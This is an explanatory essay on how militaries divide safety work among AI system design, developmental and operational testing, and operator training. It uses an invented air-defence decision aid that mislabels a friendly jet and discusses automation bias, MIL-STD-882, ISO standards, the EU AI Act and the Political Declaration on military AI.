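# Dividing responsibility between operator training and the design and testing of AI systems

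## What is being divided, and among whom

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that share a task whose result depends on both. Armed forces are building many such teams. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reports that the US military wants intelligent machines to be partners to its operators and not only tools. A team's safety can come from how engineers design the system, how it is tested before and during use, and how its operators are trained. Every programme is short of money and time, so it is always tempting to substitute one of these for another. The dispute is about how far that can work, and above all whether good training can make up for weak design or too little testing.

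### One wrong label

Suppose an air-defence crew guards an airfield with a radar and missiles. The radar produces a track for each object it follows, and an AI decision aid labels each track friendly or hostile. A decision aid is a system that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system during the task. She can accept, change or reject the label, and no missile fires until she confirms.

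The crew is invented, but its job exists in the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS air-defence systems. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a track is labelled "friend", "unknown" or "hostile" based on clues such as its location, speed and answer to an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Either a person or the software can assign the label, depending on the mode.

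One evening a friendly jet comes home low and fast with a dead transponder, and the aid labels it hostile.

The mistake began two years earlier. The developer trained the aid on recorded flights in which nearly every friendly aircraft answered the challenge, so the aid labelled a silent track hostile almost regardless of the other clues. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, calls this weakness brittleness. A brittle AI system performs well only in situations that its programming or training data cover, and it may over-generalise outside them. The developer also gave the display two labels and no way to show doubt.

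Engineers then ran the aid on thousands of recorded tracks, and it met its specified accuracy. Only eleven of those tracks were friendly aircraft with dead transponders, too few to affect the score. Next, testers had a real crew use the aid for two weeks at a range, where safety rules required every friendly pilot to fly with a working transponder. The training school built its course from the same scenarios. Its trainees learned the screens and the firing drill, but they never saw a wrong label in forty simulated raids.

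The operator has about twenty seconds to decide, and the label has always been right. But the track lies in the corridor that returning aircraft use, and the flight schedule lists a jet due at that hour, which both suggest the label is wrong this time. She confirms the label, and the missile launches.

### What each kind of safety work can change

The developer could have written a rule that no silent track inside the return corridor may carry the label "hostile". The screen would have shown "unknown", and the operator would have had to look for herself. That rule is a design control, a feature of the system that removes a hazard or makes harm less likely whatever the operator knows. It works equally well when the crew is tired or inexperienced. However, a design control covers only hazards that somebody foresaw, and it can create another risk. Under this rule, an enemy pilot who flew down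 the corridor with his transponder off would also appear as "unknown". Design controls are easiest to add before the design is settled, although developers can still add some of them to software years later.

Developmental testing checks a system against its specification and finds faults to fix. It can change the machine, because the developer is still working on it, and it can change the specification if a tester notices a gap. Had the engineers reported the aid's accuracy on silent friendly aircraft as a separate figure, the tiny sample would have been a warning. But nobody can test every combination of aircraft, altitude, weather and broken equipment, and the Pentagon's test office concedes in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

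Operational testing puts typical users in realistic conditions and checks whether the whole team can do the mission. It normally comes later, when a fault deep in the model is expensive to fix, but the results can still readily change the display, the crew's procedures, the training course and the decision to field the aid at all. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity tests at this stage to use representative users and an operationally representative environment, which may include the operators, their tactics and their training. Training is thus part of what the testers examine, and the test results include crew failures caused by poor teaching.

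Running developmental tests first and operational tests as the system matures suits a machine that stays the same once it is finished, which AI software rarely does. The National Academies committee judged this staged approach reasonable for deterministic systems (those that always give the same output for the same input) but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI, because developers keep updating the code and small changes can have unexpected effects. The committee wanted tests with users before each software update, particularly where an update changes what the user sees or how the system behaves. In the air-defence case, a crew would test the aid at a console again before a patch that lowers the threshold for "hostile" reached the airfield.

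Assurance is documented evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It changes what the people who approve and command the system may do with it, but not the machine or the operator. Evidence that the aid labels aircraft correctly over one region, among one set of air forces, gives little support for moving it to another continent. Evidence can also go out of date while the aid looks the same, because the relationship between a model's inputs and the right outputs can shift over time, which engineers call concept drift. In 2022 the National Academies committee found that the Pentagon had no system to ensure periodic checks for this drift.

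Operator training changes what people know about the aid, what they expect of it and what they do when it seems wrong. It cannot change the label on the screen or lengthen the twenty seconds. It happens before a crew deploys, and again when the system changes. The National Academies committee said trainees need to learn about their own role and the AI system, and how to interact with both the system and their human teammates. It also found that teams need practice with both accurate and inaccurate AI to cope when the system fails. The school in the example did not provide this practice. Perturbation training, in which instructors deliberately disturb a task so that the team has to adapt, might help, but the evidence for it comes mostly from all-human teams.

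More training does not automatically improve safety. Konaev and colleagues cite evidence that training can make users less complacent by teaching them how reliable the system normally is, but also that familiarity with a system leads to over-reliance. Forty raids with a perfect aid would plausibly cause such over-reliance.

Human systems integration is the engineering practice of planning a system's design, staffing, training and safety together from the start of a programme. In the example, it would have meant that the person who wrote the training course was present when an engineer first counted those eleven tracks. The National Academies committee found that these methods had so far seen only limited use with human-AI teams, partly because much AI development happens in research settings and consumer industries, where the practice is uncommon.

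### Who holds each task

The tasks belong to different people, who often work for different organisations and may never meet. The table follows American usage.

| Role | Safety work | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, often a contractor | Builds the system and its design controls, and fixes faults | Chooses the training data and the two-label display |
| Programme manager | Sets requirements, budget, schedule and test strategy | Decides whether the specification mentions dead transponders |
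| Test agency | Runs tests and reports the results | Chooses which crews sit at the console and which aircraft fly |
| Training command | Writes the course and qualifies crews | Decides whether trainees ever meet a wrong label |
| Commander | Decides where, when and in which mode crews use the system | Can order crews to hold fire on tracks in the return corridor |
| Operator | Accepts, changes or rejects each output | Has twenty seconds |

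More than one body is responsible for testing. At the Department of Defense, the office under the research and engineering chief issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A finding from one kind of testing therefore has to pass between organisations to reach the people responsible for the other.

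The developer's duties have recently become more explicit. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon software instruction has held developers fully accountable for the security, functionality and integrity of code that AI tools write for them, and has required human review of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. If an AI coding tool had written the aid's labelling rule, the development team would still be accountable for it.

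### How an operator can go wrong

Automation bias is over-reliance on a system, and it takes two forms. An error of commission is following the system's wrong advice, as the operator did when she fired on the returning jet. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, the aid might label an attacking aircraft friendly, so no alert sounds and nobody in the crew rechecks the track, although it is well outside any corridor that friendly pilots use.

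The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of correct advice because it comes from a machine. For example, after the aid raises two false alarms on Monday, an operator might dismiss a correct hostile label on Tuesday as another false alarm. Konaev and colleagues cite research in which people preferred human forecasts even though algorithms generally forecast better, and research in which people lost trust quickly after a machine's mistakes, especially early ones. Many experiments count any correct advice that the participant did not follow as aversion. This measure is broader than the definition because it includes cases where an operator overrules a correct label for a decent reason, such as a radio report that later turns out to be false.

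Both failures appear in the history of air defence. Kahn and colleagues attribute the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire incidents in 2003 partly to automation bias, and treat the 1988 shooting down of an airliner by the AEGIS cruiser *Vincennes* as a case of bias against the machine.

Trainers and designers want operators to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. That reliability can differ greatly from the system's overall accuracy. Suppose an aid correctly identifies 99 percent of aircraft that answer the IFF (identification friend or foe) query and 60 percent of those that do not, and that one aircraft in twenty does not answer. Its overall accuracy is then about 97 percent. An operator who trusts every label at 97 percent trusts the aid slightly too little on most aircraft and far too much on the silent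 ones, where a mistake may kill a friendly pilot. A calibrated operator quickly accepts labels for aircraft that answer and checks labels for those that do not. She can do so only if somebody has measured the two accuracy rates separately and told her, so calibration depends on testers and display designers as well as instructors.

The catch rate is the share of the system's errors that the operator notices and corrects in time. If the aid gives twenty wrong labels in a season and the crew corrects fifteen before they cause harm, the catch rate is 75 percent. A correction one second after an irreversible launch counts as a miss. The catch rate also needs to be read alongside the share of correct labels the crew rejects, since a crew that rejected every label would catch every error but lose all the correct labels too.

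Real catch rates can be very low. In a flight-simulator experiment that Konaev and colleagues describe, 25 pilots caught 45 percent of the automation's failures. None caught a false engine-fire alert, and all of them shut the engine down even though its other readings were normal. The group was small and the automation simpler than today's AI, so neither rate can be applied directly to an air-defence console. Still, the results are evidence against any plan that treats the operator as an independent second check. The National Academies committee similarly concluded from other studies that when an aid's recommendation is wrong, the people overseeing it become more likely to make the same error.

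### Two meanings of responsibility

"Responsibility" can mean the duty to do the safety work beforehand, or answerability afterwards, when somebody has to explain what happened and perhaps take the blame. Many people can share the duty. In the example, the developer and the programme manager were supposed to think about dead transponders, and the training command was supposed to show trainees a wrong label. Answerability tends to start with whoever acted last, so an inquiry into the lost jet would probably call the operator first.

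Official language often does not distinguish between the two. Under the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, as Konaev and colleagues summarise them, humans are responsible for the development, use and outcomes of AI systems. That covers everyone in the table without distinguishing between them. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, reports that Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. Neither phrase specifies who is responsible for what before the aid reaches the crew.

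Other texts are more specific. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the Pentagon's directive requires commanders and operators to use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. This is a duty during use, and an inquiry could later judge the operator against it. A draft defence bill that a US Senate committee finished in June 2026 links the two meanings. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would require systems whose design and use let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Commanders and operators would remain answerable, and designers would have a duty to give them a system that makes this fair.

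A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the weapons directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as part of a weapon system. That definition could cover the labelling aid, even though a person still confirms each shot.

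### Where the positions part

Four positions compete over how to divide the work. Some people put design first, because a hazard that engineers have removed cannot hurt anyone, however tired or inexperienced the crew is. The US military's system-safety standard builds this idea into its ranking of remedies. Others rely on trained operators and their organisations, because crews with similar machines can behave very differently under different doctrine, training and qualification rules. A third group wants to test people and machines together before fielding. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) takes this position, on the basis that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how it fits with its operators. A fourth group would field systems early and correct them in use, because people also die when fielding is delayed. Secretary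 of War Pete Hegseth took a version of this view in a counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026, which, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, directed commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use.

They disagree on four questions. Do the accidents so far show that a trained crew can make up for a fault in the design? How much does training reduce wrong reliance on AI in studies? How much risk can a programme leave to the operator before its risk calculations no longer hold? And who is responsible when the team fails?

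## The case for putting design first

People who put design first want a programme to remove hazards from the system wherever it can, and to leave the operator to manage only those that remain. They accept the need for training, but object to plans that rely mainly on it to keep a known fault from killing someone. Engineers developed this approach for dangerous machinery before AI existed, and the US military has included it in its safety standard for decades.

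### The ranking in MIL-STD-882

MIL-STD-882 is the Pentagon's standard for system safety, the practice of finding a system's hazards and reducing their risk throughout its life. The current edition is revision E, from 2012, with a first amendment issued as the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in revision E, but that the Air Force would prepare a revision F only if the group recommended it and a standards council approved. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still cites revision E.

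The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of revision E, divides safety work into eight elements. A programme plans its approach, lists the hazards, rates the risk of each, identifies remedies, applies them and checks that they work. The proper authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme office keeps watching for new hazards after the system enters service.

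The rating combines severity with probability. Shooting down a friendly jet is "Catastrophic", the top severity category, because somebody could die. In the standard's risk matrix, a catastrophic hazard is still a "Medium" risk even at the "Improbable" level, which generally means less than one chance in a million. A programme can get below "Medium" only by reaching the "Eliminated" level, and the standard expressly rules out doing so through doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment.

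If a programme cannot eliminate a hazard, it should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. It does so by working down five kinds of remedy, which the standard lists in order of decreasing effectiveness. This list is the order of precedence. For the wrong label at the airfield, it might look like this:

| Remedy, most effective first | In the air-defence example |
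|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | An aid that labels tracks "friendly" or "unknown" and never "hostile" |
| Alter the design to make the mishap rarer or less severe | Retrain the model on silent friendly aircraft, and add the rule for the return corridor |
| Add engineered features or devices | A lock that holds the missile until the crew has made a second identification check on a silent track |
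| Provide warning devices | An alarm when a "hostile" track matches a flight on the schedule |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | A standing order to check the schedule, and practice raids with wrong labels |

The option in the top row has drawbacks. The crew would have to decide for themselves whether a track is hostile, which takes time they may not have in a large raid, and they could still shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake. A programme manager might reasonably call that option infeasible and move to the next row. In the example, though, nobody worked down the list. The developer never recorded the hazard, so the training school did not know it needed to teach crews about it. Even someone who cares only about training needs the hazard analysis, because the course should cover whatever risk the other four rows leave.

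For catastrophic hazards, and for the "Critical" ones a category below, the standard adds that programmes should avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. The standard uses "shall" for duties and "should" here, so this is strong advice that a programme can depart from. A programme can field a system that has a deadly hazard, with training as the only protection, if the right authority accepts the risk. For risks rated "Serious" or "High", a representative of the users must also formally agree.

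There are other weaknesses. A manager under pressure can judge many design changes "not feasible", and *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard does little to define specific remedies for each level of risk. Still, the ranking has been stable. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, from the 1990s, already put procedures and training last, after safer design, safety devices and warnings. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists an order of precedence as one of ten elements that any replacement standard must contain.

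The 2023 amendment extended the standard to cover harm to civilians. According to Hales, the action plan behind it called for safety reviews to cover features such as a planned way to abort a weapon after launch. In the air-defence example, that feature would have let the crew act on a correction made one second after launch, which counts as a miss only because nobody can call the missile back.

### How the operator's time affects the testing

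The standard treats software separately because a programme cannot estimate a software function's chance of failure from historical data, as it can for a pump or a valve. The standard assesses software by how bad the result of a failure could be and how much control the software has. The Department of Defense defines five software control categories. The right-hand column of the table below gives the minimum safety work for each category where a failure could kill someone.

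| Category | What the software does | Minimum safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; run in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | The same as category 1 |
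| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent protections | As above, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | Analyse requirements and architecture; run in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | None |

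The labelling aid fits category 2 better than category 3. A person must confirm before any missile is launched, but category 3 requires redundant, independent protections, and an operator who has twenty seconds and relies mainly on the label is hardly independent of the aid. Under category 2, the developer must analyse the code as well.

A claim about the operator changes how much work the developer must do. A programme that exaggerates what its crews can catch may also examine its software less thoroughly in the same areas where the crews catch less than it claims. If a programme skips the work that the top level requires, it must record the software's contribution to risk as "High". The manager must then pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

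These categories suit ordinary software better than trained models. The fault lay in the recorded flights the developer used to train the aid, so reading every line of its code would not have exposed the problem. Analyzing the requirements might have, if someone had asked how the aid should treat a silent friendly aircraft.

### The same ranking in civil rules

ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery safety published in 2010, gives designers three steps for reducing risk. They first make the machine inherently safe, for example by reducing a moving part's force until it cannot crush a hand. They then add guards and other protective devices. Finally, they tell the user about the remaining risks, but the standard does not allow instructions to substitute for the earlier steps. The standard lists training among the measures that the user's organisation takes after the designer has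 finished.

ISO 14971 applies the same logic to medical devices. The 2019 edition ranks inherently safe design and manufacture first, protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process second, and safety information third, with training for users where appropriate.

The European Union's AI Act applies the same ranking to AI. Article 9(5) requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help control critical infrastructure, to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. For risks they cannot eliminate, they must add suitable controls where appropriate. They must also give users the required information and, where appropriate, training. They must consider what knowledge, experience and training they can expect users to have, so they cannot simply assume that users are experts.

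The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Article 16 requires the provider to ensure that the system meets the design requirements and undergoes a conformity assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the airfield's aid were a civil high-risk product, the provider would be responsible for the two-label display, and the deployer would be responsible if the crew were untrained.

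The AI system at the airfield is not a civil product, and the EU AI Act does not apply to it directly because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does cover a defence contractor's civil products, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world who place systems on the EU market.

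The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to anyone yet either. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as lifts, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the later deadlines first among eight changes for companies to prioritise. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and national bodies that firms need for compliance were late.

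The same amendment weakened a training duty. Since February 2025, the Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, because legislators found the stricter duty unsuitable for some firms and burdensome for small ones. The weaker duty already applies, but the design-first rule does not take effect until December 2027.

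### Why training comes last

A design control acts every time, whereas training has to succeed again with each operator. If postings last two years, about half of a site's operators are new every year, and the school has to teach the same lesson indefinitely.

Skills also fade without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. The skill of catching an aid's wrong labels is especially likely to fade, because a good aid is seldom wrong, so the job provides little practice.

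However, consistency has a drawback. A bad rule built into the design fails in every battery at once, while crews who differ from one another will not all make the same mistake. Putting design first therefore depends on good developmental testing.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about automated process plants and similar systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the operator's job is difficult. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, as Boeing later did with the 737 MAX. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must watch for rare faults, although even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. When a fault does occur, the operator must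 take over with rarely used skills.

Putting design first may not save money on instructors. The last irony in Bainbridge's article is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. As an aid improves, it leaves fewer errors for operators to handle, so they get less practice at handling the ones that remain.

The National Academies committee reached a similar view of monitoring in 2022, concluding that decades of research show people often struggle to oversee automated systems. It attributed this both to human limits, such as poor vigilance and misplaced trust, and to badly designed systems that hide what they are doing, leave operators with too little to do, or bias their decisions. Training can help correct misplaced trust, but it cannot add information that the designer left out of a display.

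The committee wanted AI systems that let operators see what the system is doing and why, in real time and without giving them too much information. It found that much research on explaining AI serves developers, and far less serves users in practical settings. These users often work under time pressure, so they need explanations they can read quickly.

Poor design also creates work for operators. According to the National Academies, operators of a brittle system may unexpectedly have to take on tasks it cannot handle, and may also have to watch for signs that an enemy is deceiving it. If a programme fields such a system and promises training, the crew may still have to do this work on top of their usual duties.

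Yet the committee also called training essential, because operators must understand how the system behaves to know how far to trust it. Its conclusions do not support cutting the training budget once the interface is good, even though they support the claim that training cannot replace a good interface.

Human systems integration is meant to settle such trade-offs early. A programme that plans the display and the training course together can compare the cost of adding a third label with the cost of teaching every new crew to work without it. If the programme plans the course only after the display is finished, the course is the only part that is still cheap to change.

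The National Academies committee gave a medical example of what happens when developers skip this work. An AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The obstacles lay in the clinics' working conditions, so the developers discovered them only in the field. The committee contrasted this with successful clinical systems whose developers had worked back and forth with users throughout. Engineers who put design first still need to work with operators, because a design team that never watches a crew at work will miss hazards that an operator could have pointed out.

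### Taking the task away from the operator

If people are poor monitors, designers could stop asking them to monitor. Frank Kendall made that argument at a round table in July 2026. He was US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025 and, according to ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, had earlier run Pentagon acquisition. Stassis (2026), in *‘Let the AI do it’*, reports Kendall's view that machines can sometimes outperform human operators. Kendall would let the AI decide once it makes the better decision, subject to conditions about testing, confidence in the system and training.

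Simple algebra shows when he would be right. Suppose the aid is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the operator's catch rate is *c*, and she wrongly rejects a share *r* of the aid's correct labels. The error rate is *e* without her and *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r* with her. She makes the team more accurate only if *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*, meaning she corrects more errors than she introduces.

The aid described earlier correctly labels 99 percent of aircraft that answer the IFF query and 60 percent of those that do not. If the operator catches 45 percent of its errors, a rate borrowed from the pilots in the flight-simulator experiment, she helps only if she wrongly rejects fewer than about one in 220 correct labels for aircraft that answer, or fewer than 30 percent for those that do not.

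These figures support letting the aid label the aircraft that answer and leaving the silent ones to the operator. But they give every error equal weight, and killing a friendly pilot may be much worse or much less bad than letting an attacker through, depending on what the attacker is carrying. The split also recreates Bainbridge's problem, because the operator would see only hard cases and lose the routine work that keeps her familiar with normal traffic.

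Kendall's condition about testing is also demanding. The developer's test set held only eleven silent friendly aircraft. Even if the aid had labelled all eleven correctly, the result would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 24 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Nobody could responsibly hand the silent tracks over to the aid on that evidence. Under MIL-STD-882, removing the operator would also move the aid into category 1, so the programme could not use her removal as a reason to analyse the software less.

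Kendall does not want to remove people everywhere. Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) reports from the same event that he wants pilots to use simulations and exercises to build trust in Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous aircraft intended to fly with crewed fighters. He said that in simulated battles, pilots who had these aircraft were beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. This is a former secretary's description of simulations, without figures, and it supports designing good teams of pilots and semi-autonomous aircraft more than it supports removing the pilots.

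He also recalled flying in an F-16 that AI had modified. Its testers collected data in flight, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day. No training school could change the habits of a whole force that quickly. But users must test the changed software before crews receive it, and organising that test takes more than one night.

### What designers cannot foresee

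The obvious objection is that designers cannot foresee what will happen in a war. An enemy studies a defence for gaps and can exploit any fixed rule, such as the one for the return corridor. Even without an enemy, the National Academies committee notes, the events that push a system past its limits are rare and often arise from subtle interactions that are hard to anticipate. On this view, a programme needs a capable operator because its hazard list is incomplete.

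Supporters of putting design first reply that nobody trained for the unforeseen case either, because an instructor cannot write a drill for a fault that nobody has imagined. At the airfield, the school failed to anticipate the dead transponder, as did the developer and the testers.

The reply is stronger against drills than against training in general skill. Bainbridge accepted that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. The National Academies committee recommended simulated practice with disruptions and novel events, but said that finding effective ways to train human-AI teams would take considerable research. Training schools cannot yet be counted on to produce operators who can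 handle any situation.

An operator can handle a surprise only if she has evidence that the aid lacks and enough time to use it. The operator in the example had that evidence in the flight schedule and the track's position, but she had only twenty seconds and a screen that could not show uncertainty. Design largely determines how much time an operator has and what her screen can show, even for faults that no designer predicted. A developer who has never thought of a dead transponder can still make the aid show "unknown" when a track looks unlike its training data, and can give the missile an abort command.

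Such general precautions also have limits. An enemy who makes every track look strange could fill the screen with "unknown" labels and leave the crew to sort out a whole raid by hand. The crew would then need skills that had faded while they relied on a dependable aid.

After the first friendly jet is lost, a commander can order crews within the hour to hold fire in the corridor, while a tested software change may take weeks. MIL-STD-882 does not forbid such an order, because the standard ranks remedies by effectiveness rather than speed. The risk is that the order works for a few months, the programme stops paying for the software change, and the temporary order becomes the only protection against a catastrophic hazard.

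## The case for relying on trained operators and their organisations

This position relies on remedies that a commander can apply without asking the developer, such as the order to hold fire in the return corridor. Its supporters accept that engineers should fix known faults, but they expect some faults to remain. They regard trained people, in units with sound doctrine and strict certification, as the main protection against those remaining faults. Doctrine is a force's official guidance on how its units fight and use their equipment. Certification is a formal test that a person or crew must pass before doing a job.

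### Why armed forces look to their own people

An armed force that buys an AI aid may have little say over the model inside it. The contractor chooses the training data, and a software change may need a new contract as well as new tests. But the force recruits its operators, writes their courses, examines them and can remove them from the console, whereas a carmaker cannot require its customers to take refresher training. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that militaries may be uniquely placed to lead in the responsible use of AI because they have so much control over their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training.

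Kahn argues that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the machine does, creates a false sense of security, and that the most important dangers come from how people and machines interact. Her remedy includes both better doctrine and better design, so she supports investing in the organisation around the operator but does not rank it above everything else.

People can also respond to situations that no specification covered, as the operator at the airfield could have done with the flight schedule. Wood (2026) adds in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who use a machine regularly develop a feel for it. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with the vehicle before he can say why.

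The last reason is legal. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Wood points out that an AI system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without taking into account who is standing near them. He quotes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for people to be able "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

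That phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. Kahn notes that it covers the full range of systems, including lethal autonomous weapons. A commander might exercise the judgement hours before a shot, when she decides where to switch the system on and for how long. The legal argument therefore supports training commanders at least as strongly as training console operators.

### What the training contains

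*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) recommends that operators study the machine's limits and their own habits of trust. Christianson and Herdt were serving officers in the US Air Force and Navy, and Cooke was a researcher. In a lesson on limits, the air-defence crew would learn the aid's accuracy separately for aircraft that answer the IFF query and for those that don't. They would also learn what gap in the training data causes the difference, so that they could guess at related weaknesses, such as trouble with a friendly aircraft whose transponder answers late.

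The lesson on trust would cover behavioural adaptation, the tendency to take more risks with equipment that seems safe. Christianson and colleagues report that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them. Citing road-safety research, they argue that people who know about this tendency can correct it. That may not hold at a missile console, where an operator may have only twenty seconds to reflect, less time than drivers usually have.

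The next element is practice on the aid's real errors, because a trainee who knows about a weakness may still fail to spot it on a screen. Instructors replay tracks that the aid mislabelled in tests, and trainees have to find the mistakes. Suppose the school's forty simulated raids contain ten tracks each, and errors occur at the aid's true rate. A trainee would then see about twelve wrong labels in 400, eight of them on silent aircraft, compared with none in the original course. The school could plant more errors to give her more practice, but it would have to tell her the real rate, or she might leave the course rejecting too many correct labels.

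Crews also need a fixed routine for independent checks, which use evidence from sources other than the aid. The operator might check the flight schedule and the return corridor before she reads the aid's label, because the label could influence how she interprets the other evidence. If those two checks and a radio call take five seconds each, they use fifteen of her twenty seconds. That is too slow for every track in a large raid, so a commander might require the routine only for silent tracks, about one in twenty. With a fixed routine, she doesn't have to decide whether to check, which matters because she will be tempted to skip checks when the aid is usually right.

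Takeover drills prepare the crew to work without the aid. Crew members practise labelling tracks by hand and learn when to switch the aid off, perhaps after two confirmed errors in an hour. They must also learn when to leave a machine alone. Kahn writes that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the right angle for clearing the deck, and a pilot who tries to correct it makes a crash more likely. The Navy's manual tells pilots to monitor the launch closely but try not to intervene.

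Certification should test what crews do as well as what they know. An assessed raid exercise would include wrong labels, and examiners would count both the errors a crew caught and the correct labels it rejected. The US Navy's AEGIS crews are the usual example of strict qualification. Christianson and colleagues compare AI operators with military aircrew, who train throughout the year under continuous evaluation, and want forces to monitor the operator's performance alongside the machine's. A unit could record how long each operator takes to confirm a label and recall anyone who confirms every label within a second.

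How often crews need a refresher depends on how fast their skills fade and how often the software changes. If the developer updates the aid every three months, a crew with an annual certificate could spend nine months of the year using versions the crew has not been assessed on. A force could avoid this by tying the certificate to a software version and briefly reassessing crews after any update that changes the labels or the display.

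Dubrow and Orvis (2019) would select operators as well as train them. *Human-Machine Teaming*, their conceptual paper, which reports no experiment, suggests choosing people who tolerate ambiguity, because such people may cope better when an AI system changes without warning. Dubrow and Orvis would also teach operators perspective-taking, the skill of working out how a situation looks to a teammate, an idea they take from research on multicultural teams.

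Their other suggestions suit weapons less well. They favour people with a high propensity to trust, and agreeable people who may accept an AI system's decisions without fully understanding them. In a missile operator, these tendencies would be close to automation bias, so an air-defence school would have good reason to look for sceptics.

### Training and testing in the Political Declaration

Dozens of governments have endorsed both training and testing in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. Under paragraph G, one of its ten measures, states should ensure that people who use military AI or approve its use "are trained so they sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help them make judgements that fit the context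 and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

Under Paragraph I, military AI should undergo "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of its safety, security and effectiveness, within well-defined uses and throughout each system's life. If a system keeps learning or updating, states should use processes such as monitoring to make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded.

The Declaration does not rank its paragraph on training (G) or its paragraph on testing (I) above the other. Steene and Jenks (2023) treat the measures as mutually reinforcing in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both are Pentagon lawyers and policy advisers, and one helped to develop the Declaration. They say that testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure become more serious. They do not say the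 same of training, and paragraph G sets no minimum hours, examination or refresher interval. A state could claim to have followed paragraph G after giving its air-defence crews a one-hour lecture, and paragraph I after testing that included almost no silent friendly aircraft.

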